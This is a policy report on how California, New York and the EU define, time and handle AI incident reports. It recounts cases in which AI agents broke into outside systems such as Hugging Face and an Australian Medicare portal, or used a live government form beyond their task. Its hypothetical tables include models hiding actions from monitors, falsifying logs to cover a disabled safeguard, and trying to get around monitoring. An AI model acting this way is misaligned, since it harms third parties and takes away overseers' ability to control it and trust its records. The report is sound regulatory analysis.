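Few commentators have debated the deception clause. Most have assumed that SB 53 did not cover the attack and have objected to the law itself. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes a high bar for reporting, met only by deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that materialises. This summary omits the deception clause but matches how Cal OES applied the law. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which their agents had entered other organisations' systems, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

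A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is surely correct, but it does not explain why this incident was not reportable. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Without a published interpretation of the reporting test, outsiders cannot tell whether a company had nothing to report or interpreted the law in its own favour.

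State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. GovAI, a research organisation, points to a broader failure. Several jurisdictions already required incident reporting, but the public learned of this year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

### Choosing an instrument

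An agency can explain a definition in a regulation, in guidance, in a reporting form or in a code that companies help to write. The EU has used three of these for incident reporting.

| Instrument | Example | Does it bind companies? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Rules that DIGIT may adopt under the RAISE Act | Yes | Takes months to adopt and to change |
| Non-binding guidance | European Commission's draft on high-risk systems, September 2025 | No | A company can argue for its own reading in court |
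| Reporting template | Commission's template for models with systemic risk, 4 November 2025 | Not by itself | Shapes what a report contains more than which events companies report |
| Code of practice | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Only those that sign | Companies can refuse |

The Commission's draft guidance covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, and excludes general-purpose models. A frontier developer therefore cannot rely on it, but its method is worth copying. The draft explains each part of the statutory definition with a concrete case. For example, it illustrates "indirectly" with a system that misreads a medical scan, which leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The Commission gave the public about six weeks to comment.

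For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Commission published a template instead. It follows the Code of Practice, under which a provider should describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, the response and, when known, the root cause. This is far more than the four items the American states collect. A template is quick to produce and makes reports comparable, but a company uses it only after deciding that it has an incident to report.

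The code took more than nine months to write, with contributions from companies, academics and civil society groups. Developers are more likely to accept definitions they helped to draft, and signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. These incentives were not enough to persuade Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025.

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published another voluntary federal document, which sets out practices for preparing for and responding to AI incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A White House task force is also designing a process for AI companies to report breaches to federal officials. These efforts could matter in California because Cal OES may designate a federal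 guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules, provided its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the designated document would then break state law if it failed to meet those standards. A clear federal definition could therefore become enforceable in California, but only against companies that opted in.

### What Cal OES is free to publish

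California makes it unusually difficult for agencies to issue ordinary guidance. Under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, a generally applied standard that interprets the law an agency administers is a regulation, whatever the agency calls it. The agency may not issue or use one without formal rulemaking, which includes at least 45 days for public comment and a review by the state's Office of Administrative Law. Lawyers in California call a rule that skips this process an "underground regulation". In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court held a labour agency's written enforcement policy void for this reason, although the court then interpreted the underlying law in much the same way as the agency had.

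A web page headed "How Cal OES interprets 'deceptive techniques'" would probably be an underground regulation. Cal OES could try to fix this by adopting the interpretation formally, but the only regulations SB 53 expressly authorises it to make are about federal substitutes. It might find a broader power elsewhere in state law, but a developer might challenge its use of that power. Cal OES therefore has less room to explain the law than an agency that cannot make binding rules but can still publish non-binding guidance.

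It still has some useful options:

- It can publish a reporting form with instructions, as long as they add no new requirements.
- It can answer a company's question about that company's own incident. Snow's statement about Hugging Face was a judgment of this sort, on one set of facts.
- It can publish a summary of its past answers and decisions without commentary, which the court in *Tidewater* expressly allowed.
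- It can state a reading that is the only one the law can legally bear, though few of the disputed phrases have one.

The best plan is probably to invite written questions, answer them promptly and publish the answers with company names removed. The collection of answers would grow slowly, and a company with an embarrassing incident may prefer not to ask. Legislators could get guidance sooner by asking the Attorney General for a formal opinion on the deception clause. Courts give these opinions weight, but the Attorney General's office generally declines questions already in litigation, and it sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by the company's agents.

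As of 21 August 2026, Cal OES did not appear to have started on any of this. Its web page for the act, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, linked to the reporting portal, gave background from the act's findings and quoted the duty to file internal-use summaries, but did not explain the four-part test. Members of the public can also use the portal, and they are even less likely than companies to know what qualifies.

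New York can issue guidance more easily because its administrative procedure law exempts from rulemaking any explanatory statement that has no legal effect of its own. DIGIT can therefore publish examples now and turn the important ones into binding rules later.

### From questions to published guidance

Guidance should begin with the questions companies are already asking. Large developers have to register with DIGIT, so it can write to each of them and ask for three events from the past year that they were unsure how to classify. It should ask the same of outside evaluators and of companies that host or use the models, such as Hugging Face, which would have had a more useful answer than most developers.

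Staff then draft the guidance around borderline cases, because nobody needs help with the obvious ones. Hoefer describes a good candidate. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. A table of examples might begin like this, with the first four cases invented:

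| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| In a test written to provoke deception, a model hides its actions from a monitor. The effects stay inside the test environment. | Not reportable: the evaluation exception applies | Not reportable: no harm |
| During ordinary coding work, a model falsifies logs to hide that it has switched off a safeguard against cyberattacks. | Probably reportable under the deception clause | Not reportable unless harm follows |
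| A thief copies a model's weights and injures nobody. | Not reportable | Signatories of the code report it as a cybersecurity breach |
| A customer uses a released model to plan one killing and carries it out. | Not reportable: one death, and no loss of control | Probably reportable, because the model indirectly led to a death |
| Anthropic's model submits visa applications on a live website. | Not reportable: the model did not deceive Anthropic | Probably not reportable |
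| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. | Arguable, and probably reportable under the deception clause | Signatories of the code report it as a cyberattack |

Each example needs a sentence of reasoning that companies can apply to facts the agency did not foresee. Varying one fact at a time also helps. For example, the answer might change if Anthropic's model had deleted the record of its submissions, because the model would then have deceived Anthropic, but 20 incomplete visa applications are weak evidence of catastrophic risk.

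The agency should next consult on the guidance. Developers will come forward without prompting, but they have an interest in narrow readings of the reporting requirement, so the agency has to seek out people with other interests. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest in New York's reporting system. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable method for minimising this. The examples in the guidance should therefore never depend on a model's own account of why it acted.

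The guidance has to come out before the duty starts, which in New York leaves four weeks, too little time for a full consultation. DIGIT could publish ten worked examples in December, label them provisional, accept comments until March and issue a revised set in the spring. Companies would probably rather have imperfect examples on 1 January than wait until June for excellent ones. DIGIT should also promise not to refer a company to the Attorney General merely for following an example that DIGIT later changes.

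### Revising the definition

Guidance can clarify a definition but cannot change it. The yearly review by the California Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027, will not change the definition of a reportable incident either, because it covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

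The review still affects which incidents companies report, because an event counts only if it involves a frontier model. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, and would consider autonomy, tool use and the setting in which a model operates. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models small enough to run locally could power a self-spreading computer worm. Their criteria fit the danger better, but the department must also favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and developers cannot know before training which tools customers will later connect to a model.

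Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, in consultation with Cal OES. One item was to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, including those that had recently come to light.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on the day it was due, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. The governor's announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), lists expanded incident reporting among the recommendations, but only in general terms. The report also recommends letting the state order a dangerous model shut down, after which Cal OES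 would have to investigate and update its safety guidance. The recommendations are not binding until legislators act on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign one.

In August, OpenAI also called on California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation for attempts to get around security controls. This would make the law tougher, as Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, and other reporters said. Monitoring is a separate duty from reporting, however, so a developer would be more likely to notice an escape but might still not report it to Cal OES.

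To address this gap, GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a clause might cover any event in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its developer's control, or defeats a safeguard on which the developer's safety framework relies, whether or not harm results. It would plainly cover the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's visa applications would remain borderline, since anyone may open the application form.

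The main argument against a wider test is workload. Random Lengths News refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If Cal OES received 60 such reports a year and spent three working days on each, they would take 180 days, or most of one employee's year, which even an office with two positions could manage. A clause that covered every odd result in every internal test could bring in thousands of reports and make the serious ones harder to find. The test keeps the number down by requiring that the model reached someone else's system or defeated a safeguard that the company had relied on.

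Another drawback is that California's definition would no longer match those of New York and Illinois. New York's office may be able to make the same change by rule, while Illinois would probably need new legislation.

In the meantime, Cal OES could invite companies to report near misses voluntarily, which requires no interpretation of the test. The obstacle is that these reports might not be confidential. SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law, but a near miss is by definition not a critical safety incident, so a journalist might be able to obtain a voluntary report. If legislators widen the definition, they should also extend the exemption to voluntary reports.

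## Setting reporting deadlines

Setting a deadline for incident reports involves choosing which event starts the period (the reporting trigger), how long the period lasts, and what the first report has to contain. Public debate is mostly about the length, but the trigger can matter more. For example, a report due 72 hours after a company finishes its investigation may arrive later than one due 15 days after the first alarm.

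### The current deadlines

California gives developers 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES, according to the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces. If a developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES, which might therefore hear about the most urgent incidents two weeks after the police do. The 24-hour duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and apart from the deception clause, the definition of such an incident requires that harm has already happened.

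New York gives developers 72 hours to report, starting from either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, which restates the final text closely. New York also has the same 24-hour duty as California, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a company that tells the police must still report to DIGIT.

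The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no fixed number of days. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists these deadlines and the contents of each report.

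| | What starts the period | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Optional |
| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to believe so reasonably | 72 hours | Optional, unless DIGIT makes a rule |
| EU, AI Act | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU, Code of Practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved; final report within 60 days after that |

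The Code allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a failed power grid. This difference makes sense if the deadlines are meant to limit further harm, since a grid disruption gets worse by the hour and other authorities can respond to it.

"Without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline, so the AI Office could argue that a provider should have reported the same afternoon, while a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that three weeks was reasonable.

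### How a company can delay the trigger

A company may not know about an incident when it happens, so the reporting period should start later. It can start when the company notices the incident, when it has good reason to think the incident is reportable, or when it formally decides that it is. The later the starting point, the more control the company has over it.

Suppose that on 1 March a monitoring tool shows that a model has deleted part of its own activity log, and an engineer opens a ticket. The company's lawyers advise against classifying the event until the engineers have found the root cause, which takes six weeks. On 12 April the company determines that a critical safety incident occurred, and on 15 April it reports the incident. If the 72 hours started only when the company made its determination, the report would be on time.

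New York's "reasonable belief" test closes most of this gap, but the act does not specify which starting point applies when the two differ. A company that learned the facts on a Monday and made its determination that Friday could claim that its report was due the following Monday, while DIGIT would want it by Thursday of the first week. The test also depends on what the company has learned, so a company that never opens the engineer's ticket can say it has not learned the facts.

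California's word "discovering" has a similar weakness. A developer might discover an incident when it sees the model's behaviour, or only when it concludes that the behaviour meets the legal definition. On the second reading, California in effect has a determination trigger.

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to notify a regulator of a personal data breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it. Under European Data Protection Board guidance, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before reaching that point, but it must start the investigation promptly.

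A case involving Twitter concerned when the 72-hour reporting period began. A bug had made some users' private tweets public, and Twitter's American parent company received a report of it on 26 December 2018. Staff there had assessed it as a possible data breach by 3 January, but the data protection officer of the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible, did not learn of it until 7 January. The subsidiary notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission the next day, which it counted as within 72 hours. The commission decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January and fined it €450,000.

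The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals, 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident. The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes that the incident has occurred. In its proposed rule of April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) expected a company's preliminary analysis to take hours rather than days. It also expected technical staff to form the belief without waiting for executives.

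The duty does not apply until a final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026. Anyone borrowing from the rule should check the Federal Register for its latest text and effective date.

DIGIT could adapt these ideas for AI developers:

- The 72 hours run from whichever of the two starting points comes first.
- A developer has learned a fact once anyone who works on its safety, security or monitoring has learned it, including staff of affiliates and contractors.
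- After a credible alert, the developer has 24 hours for a preliminary check. DIGIT then presumes a reasonable belief unless the developer has recorded in writing why it does not have one.
- A credible warning from a victim or an outside researcher counts as an alert.

The presumption would have to be a binding rule because it changes what a company must prove. The other items could begin as guidance. DIGIT should also let companies withdraw mistaken reports, and it should adopt the European Commission's position, as described by act legal, that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without these protections, a strict trigger gives lawyers another reason to keep engineers from writing things down.

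### What a shorter period does to the reports

Three days after an alert, a developer probably knows what the model did and has stopped it. The developer may not know which safeguard failed, how long the problem had existed or whether other models have the same problem. After 15 days it can often answer those questions, but by then another organisation may have had an open security hole for two weeks.

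Short deadlines also make more work for the agency. Reports contain little detail and some are wrong, so staff have to ask for the missing information. The agency needs someone on duty at night and on weekends, which costs far more than daytime cover. With long deadlines, a small team can keep office hours and read fuller reports, but these will seldom arrive in time for it to prevent harm.

A short period also encourages companies to report things that do not qualify. In the first months of the GDPR, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office took about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of these calls, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting. Officials also complained that reports were incomplete and that organisations reported everything as a precaution. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a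 day across Europe in the year to January 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lengthening the period to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches.

DIGIT will supervise only a handful of large developers, so it is unlikely to face anything like those volumes. The British phone line is still worth copying, because a ten-minute call can save the developer from writing a report and the regulator from reviewing it. These figures mainly reflect workload and do not show whether faster notification reduced harm.

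The agency can make a short deadline easier to meet by asking for less at first. The American states ask for only four items, but one of them, the reasons the incident qualifies, requires legal analysis that a company may not have finished in 72 hours. DIGIT's form could accept provisional reasons. The states require the date of the incident but not two other useful facts, the date the company discovered it and whether the danger is over. Without the discovery date, the agency cannot tell from the report whether the company filed on time.

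Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company's first report should include seven items, as far as the company knows them. They include any available evidence of the model's role and any actions the company recommends to the authorities. The root cause and any related pattern of near misses can come later. The company notes anything that is missing. act legal points out that one would expect the Commission's template to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Such a field would help readers tell versions of the same report apart.

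### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

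The case is most useful for its dates. On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* built a timeline from them, in Australian time:

- 19 June, about 4 to 5 am: the agent breaks into the portal, after failing to get non-public data from another government body.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
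- 10 September, 2:42 am: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- 11 September, 2:12 pm: the agency's cybersecurity staff find the email.
- 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability, inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach.

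OpenAI's email came 83 days after the break-in. The dates in some reports are 84 days apart because they use the American date for the break-in, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email.

OpenAI probably broke no reporting law. Nobody was hurt, and The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that government sources thought a breach of Australian law unlikely. But suppose that the incident had been reportable everywhere, and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August:

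| Rule | Report due | How late the email was | Latest discovery date that would make the email on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (proposed in California) | 14 August | 27 days | 8 September |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | 7 September |
| EU Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 days | 5 September |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | 26 August |

The exact date OpenAI learned of the break-in is not public. It began its review after the Hugging Face attack in July, so it may have known days or weeks before 12 August, in which case all the estimates of how late it reported would increase. To meet even California's deadline, OpenAI would have to show that its August note recorded only a suspicion and that it discovered the incident two weeks later. That defence would be weaker in New York, where a note describing entry into a government server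 would be good evidence of a reasonable belief.

The table also shows that the length of the period makes little difference, since the strictest deadline falls only 13 days before the most generous one. Of the 83 days, 54 passed before the date of OpenAI's note, and for most of that time none of the periods would have been running. To shorten that part of the delay, legislators would have to either require companies to monitor their agents, as OpenAI itself has urged California to do, or start the period when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. Companies would reasonably object that the second option invites officials to judge with hindsight.

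The government's delays also mattered. OpenAI had written to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the email. A weekend followed, and the portal stayed online for more than five days after the warning. When the signals directorate asked to speak to OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, the call was scheduled for five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the way the company had notified the government was "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He had a point about the mailbox, but an agency that wants reports within 72 hours should also set itself a deadline for reading them, and the American state laws set no such deadline.

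The reporting sections of those laws also require a developer to tell the state, but not the organisation whose systems its model entered. OpenAI's report would therefore have gone to the state agency, and Services Australia would have left the portal open until that agency passed on the warning.

### California's 48-hour proposal

The Government Operations Agency's November report recommends cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. The agency consulted Cal OES, which would receive the 48-hour reports (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

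The change could come quickly. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation, which he wants passed before he leaves office. If legislators need longer, Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law.

There is a good case for a much shorter period. Large developers already have security teams that respond to incidents at any hour. From January they must report to New York within 72 hours anyway, so the extra time in California gains them little. It also means Cal OES could learn of an incident at a San Francisco company 12 days after officials in New York. Federal officials want fast reports too; Hoefer notes that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has said developers must "immediately disclose" incidents.

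The case for 48 hours rather than 72 is weaker. The people who know most about an incident on its second day are usually the ones trying to stop it, and writing a report would take them away from that work. A company that discovered an incident at 6 pm on a Friday would have to report by 6 pm on Sunday, when a unit with two positions is unlikely to have anyone at work. Legislators are also considering a wider definition of a reportable incident. If both changes took effect, companies would have less time to classify a larger number of doubtful events, and many would report everything.

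On balance, California would do better to match New York's 72-hour deadline. A different deadline would give companies one more to track. Companies must already report emergencies within 24 hours, and legislators could widen that duty to cover danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

Whatever deadline legislators choose, they should also require amended reports. The current 15-day deadline allows time for a fairly complete first report. If the deadline were shortened to 48 hours and amendments stayed optional, Cal OES could receive a few sentences and nothing afterwards.

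The planned federal reporting process could leave California with even less information. If Cal OES accepted a federal reporting standard as a substitute for its own, a developer that followed the federal standard would not have to send anything to the state. New York's act avoids this by requiring developers to send DIGIT a copy of any report they make to federal authorities.

### A staged schedule

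An agency can get both early warning and a full account by asking for them at different times. This schedule combines New York's period and trigger with the EU's later stages:

| Stage | Due | What the company provides | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 hours after a reasonable belief, if the danger continues or an outside organisation is exposed | A phone call: what is happening, who is at risk, and a contact who can answer questions that day | Answers at any hour and checks that the exposed organisation knows |
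| Initial report | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | The four statutory items, with provisional reasons; the date of discovery; the model; whether the incident is over; confirmation that the company has preserved its logs | Acknowledges the report within one working day |
| Full report | 15 days after a reasonable belief | The chain of events, the harm, the safeguards that failed and what the company has done | Sends written questions within ten working days |
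| Updates | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved | What has changed, even if the answer is nothing | Reviews the open file |
| Final report | 60 days after resolution, and within a year of the initial report unless the agency agrees to more time | The root cause, related near misses and changes to safeguards | Closes the file or explains what is outstanding |

Logs appear early because companies overwrite them. The final report has a one-year limit because the company will usually decide when an incident is resolved, and could otherwise delay the report indefinitely. Companies should be able to cover several similar incidents in one report, as the EU's Code allows, if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. Without this option, a review like OpenAI's could produce dozens of nearly identical reports.

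DIGIT can adopt most of the schedule by rule. Until then, it could publish the later stages as a request and ask each developer at registration whether it intends to follow them. Cal OES could make the same request, but it would need new legislation to make those stages mandatory.

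## Receiving, protecting and sorting reports

A report filed on time can still be useless if nobody reads it, it leaks to an attacker, or it goes to someone who cannot act on it. The state laws require agencies to review developers' reports and keep some of them secret, but let the agencies decide nearly everything else about how to handle them.

### The portal and the form

Cal OES receives reports through an online portal linked from the pages of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Governor of California (2026) describes as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. Cal OES sends developers and members of the public to the same link, for both incident reports and internal-use risk summaries. A single link is easy to find, but anyone can submit through it, and an attacker could attach a malicious file to a fake complaint. Cal OES should keep public submissions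 on a separate system from developers' filings, and staff should open attachments only on an isolated computer.

The law requires four items in a report, listed in the table below, but the name of the model is not one of them. According to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the same four items apply to the public and to developers. A nurse who has seen something alarming is unlikely to know why it "qualifies as a critical safety incident". The public form should put that question in ordinary words, such as "What worried you about it?", and also ask which product was involved, whether anyone is in danger now and how staff can contact the person reporting.

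The fields in the European Commission's fuller template follow Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, so the table uses the Code's list.

| Information | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Start and end dates, or the best estimates |
| Why the incident is reportable | Yes | Not a separate item |
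| What happened | Short, plain statement | The chain of events that led to the harm |
| Internal use | Yes or no | Not a separate item |
| Harm and victims | Not required | Yes |
| Model involved | Not required | Yes |
| Evidence of the model's role | Not required | A description of what is available |
| The company's response | Not required | What it has done or plans to do |
| Advice to authorities | Not required | What the company thinks they should do |
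| Root cause | Not required | Yes, including inputs, outputs and failed safeguards |
| Related near misses | Not required | Any patterns the company found in its monitoring |

Unlike the EU list, the American list includes the company's reasons for considering the incident reportable and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The reasons show how the company interprets the law, which helps the agency decide what to clarify in guidance. Staff can use the answer about internal use to decide which risk summaries to reread. The best form would therefore combine both lists, but items found only on the EU list would be optional in California, where Cal OES cannot require them.

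### Internal-use risk summaries

Large developers send these summaries every three months unless they have arranged another schedule. The laws require a summary of "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that assesses internal use once a year could argue that it has nothing to summarise in the other three quarters. The agency should ask for a one-line statement in those quarters, so that staff can tell a company that did no assessment from one that forgot to file.

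A single summary is hard to judge because the reader has little to compare it with. A series is much more informative. Suppose that a developer sends these figures during 2027:

| Quarter | Model-written code added without human review | Blocked attempts to get around monitoring | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 2 | Risk is low |
| Second | 20% | 3 | Risk is low |
| Third | 45% | 11 | Risk is low |
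| Fourth | 70% | Not given | Risk is low |

The fourth summary looks fine on its own, but someone who read all four would ask why the number of blocked attempts nearly quadrupled in the third quarter and why the company then stopped reporting it. The company may have a good answer, such as a more sensitive monitoring tool. Staff should also ask what result would have changed the conclusion, because if none could have, the company has not really assessed the evidence.

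Summaries also help staff interpret incidents. If a company's April summary described a test environment as reliable and a model escapes from it in May, the agency knows the claim was wrong and should check what else depended on it.

No law requires the figures in this example, so a company could send a page of reassurances instead. According to CalMatters, California's November recommendations would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That would give staff at least one number to compare across companies.

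### Who may see a report

California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, and California also exempts whistleblower reports. A journalist or competitor therefore cannot get the exempt documents with a records request, but the exemption does not by itself stop a court from ordering an agency to produce them in a lawsuit.

The rules on sharing differ more than they first appear to:

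| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency may share | Incident reports and whistleblower reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| With whom | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | Other government bodies |
| Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | The agency must "strongly consider" the risks | The agency may consider the risks |
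| After sharing | No separate rule | The shared copy stays exempt from New York's records law |

California's list omits internal-use summaries. If a summary suggested that a model could help make a nerve agent, DIGIT would have express authority to show it to a federal laboratory, but Cal OES would not.

Under the statute, Cal OES and the Attorney General "may" share incident reports with legislators and the governor but are not required to, although CalMatters (2025) wrote that the reports "will be shared", possibly with redactions. Legislators are guaranteed only the anonymised yearly report, so if they want to see individual reports, they should agree on a procedure with Cal OES before the first serious incident.

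New York's exemption still applies when a report is shared with other agencies, as IRMI notes, but New York cannot change federal law. A copy sent to a federal agency becomes subject to the Freedom of Information Act. That act has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, which would probably cover most of a report, though federal officials and judges would decide.

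### Protecting the store

A collection of these reports would be valuable to a spy or a criminal because it could show which safeguards failed at each leading developer, which weaknesses have not been fixed, and how far each company has automated its own research.

In January 2024 intruders got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system that CISA used to collect chemical plants' assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that anyone copied them, but it still had to warn the people and companies concerned. Congress had let the underlying programme lapse six months earlier, but CISA still held its sensitive files.

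Both state laws require precautions for reports related to internal use. California limits access to staff with a "specific need to know". The laws do not expressly extend this protection to an incident report about a publicly released model, even if it describes an unrepaired weakness. Agencies should apply the same restrictions to everything developers send, and add some of their own:

- Companies leave working attack instructions out of the written report. If a reviewer needs them, the company shows them in a supervised session and keeps the file.
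- The system logs every time someone opens a report, and a person outside the unit checks the log each month.
- Staff never paste a report into a commercial AI system, which might belong to the company that filed it or to a competitor.
- When staff close a file, they delete technical attachments that records law does not require them to keep.

Tighter access may cause the agency to miss an emergency, for example if only two people can open a report and both are on holiday. The duty officer therefore needs to see a short alert with the danger, the organisations exposed and a phone number, without access to the rest of the file.

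### What confidentiality did for aviation

According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the experts who advised California before SB 53 recommended a government-run reporting system modelled on those in aviation and healthcare. Under their proposal, developers would have to submit reports and users could do so voluntarily.

The American aviation reporting system grew out of a failure to share a warning. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, narrowly missing the ground. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

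The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to their own regulator. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts read each report and may phone the pilot for details. They then remove the pilot's name and return the part of the form that shows it. NASA warns the aviation authorities about urgent hazards and publishes anonymised accounts. It does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. NASA says it has received more than two million reports without exposing anyone's identity.

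A 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported mistakes. Reports to Naviair, the country's air traffic control service, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality alone cannot explain the increase.

An AI agency can copy only part of NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual incident may identify the company even if it isn't named. The company's lawyers will also read the report before it is submitted, whereas a pilot can describe a mistake without legal review. Confidentiality will probably encourage developers to include more technical detail, but do less to make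 them admit fault.

The most useful part to copy is NASA's practice of sharing the lesson from a report without the name. If one developer's agents escape through a flaw in widely used testing software, every other developer needs to know about the flaw that day, but not whose agents found it.

### A triage procedure

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues name three early choices that will affect how California manages AI risk "for years to come": how to triage incident information, which companies the policies should cover, and how detailed safety frameworks should be. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, and Mark Ghilarducci, a former Cal OES director, sat on the advisory group.

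This procedure would suit a small office. Each level has one decision and one person responsible for it.

| Level | Which reports belong here | Decision | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergency | People or essential services are in danger now, or a model is still acting outside its developer's control | Whom to alert | Duty officer | 1 hour |
| 2. Urgent | The event is over, but others are exposed to the same weakness or a thief has a model's weights | Whom to warn, and what to tell them | Head of the AI unit | 24 hours |
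| 3. Standard | A reportable incident with no continuing danger | Accept the account or send written questions | Technical reviewer | 10 working days |
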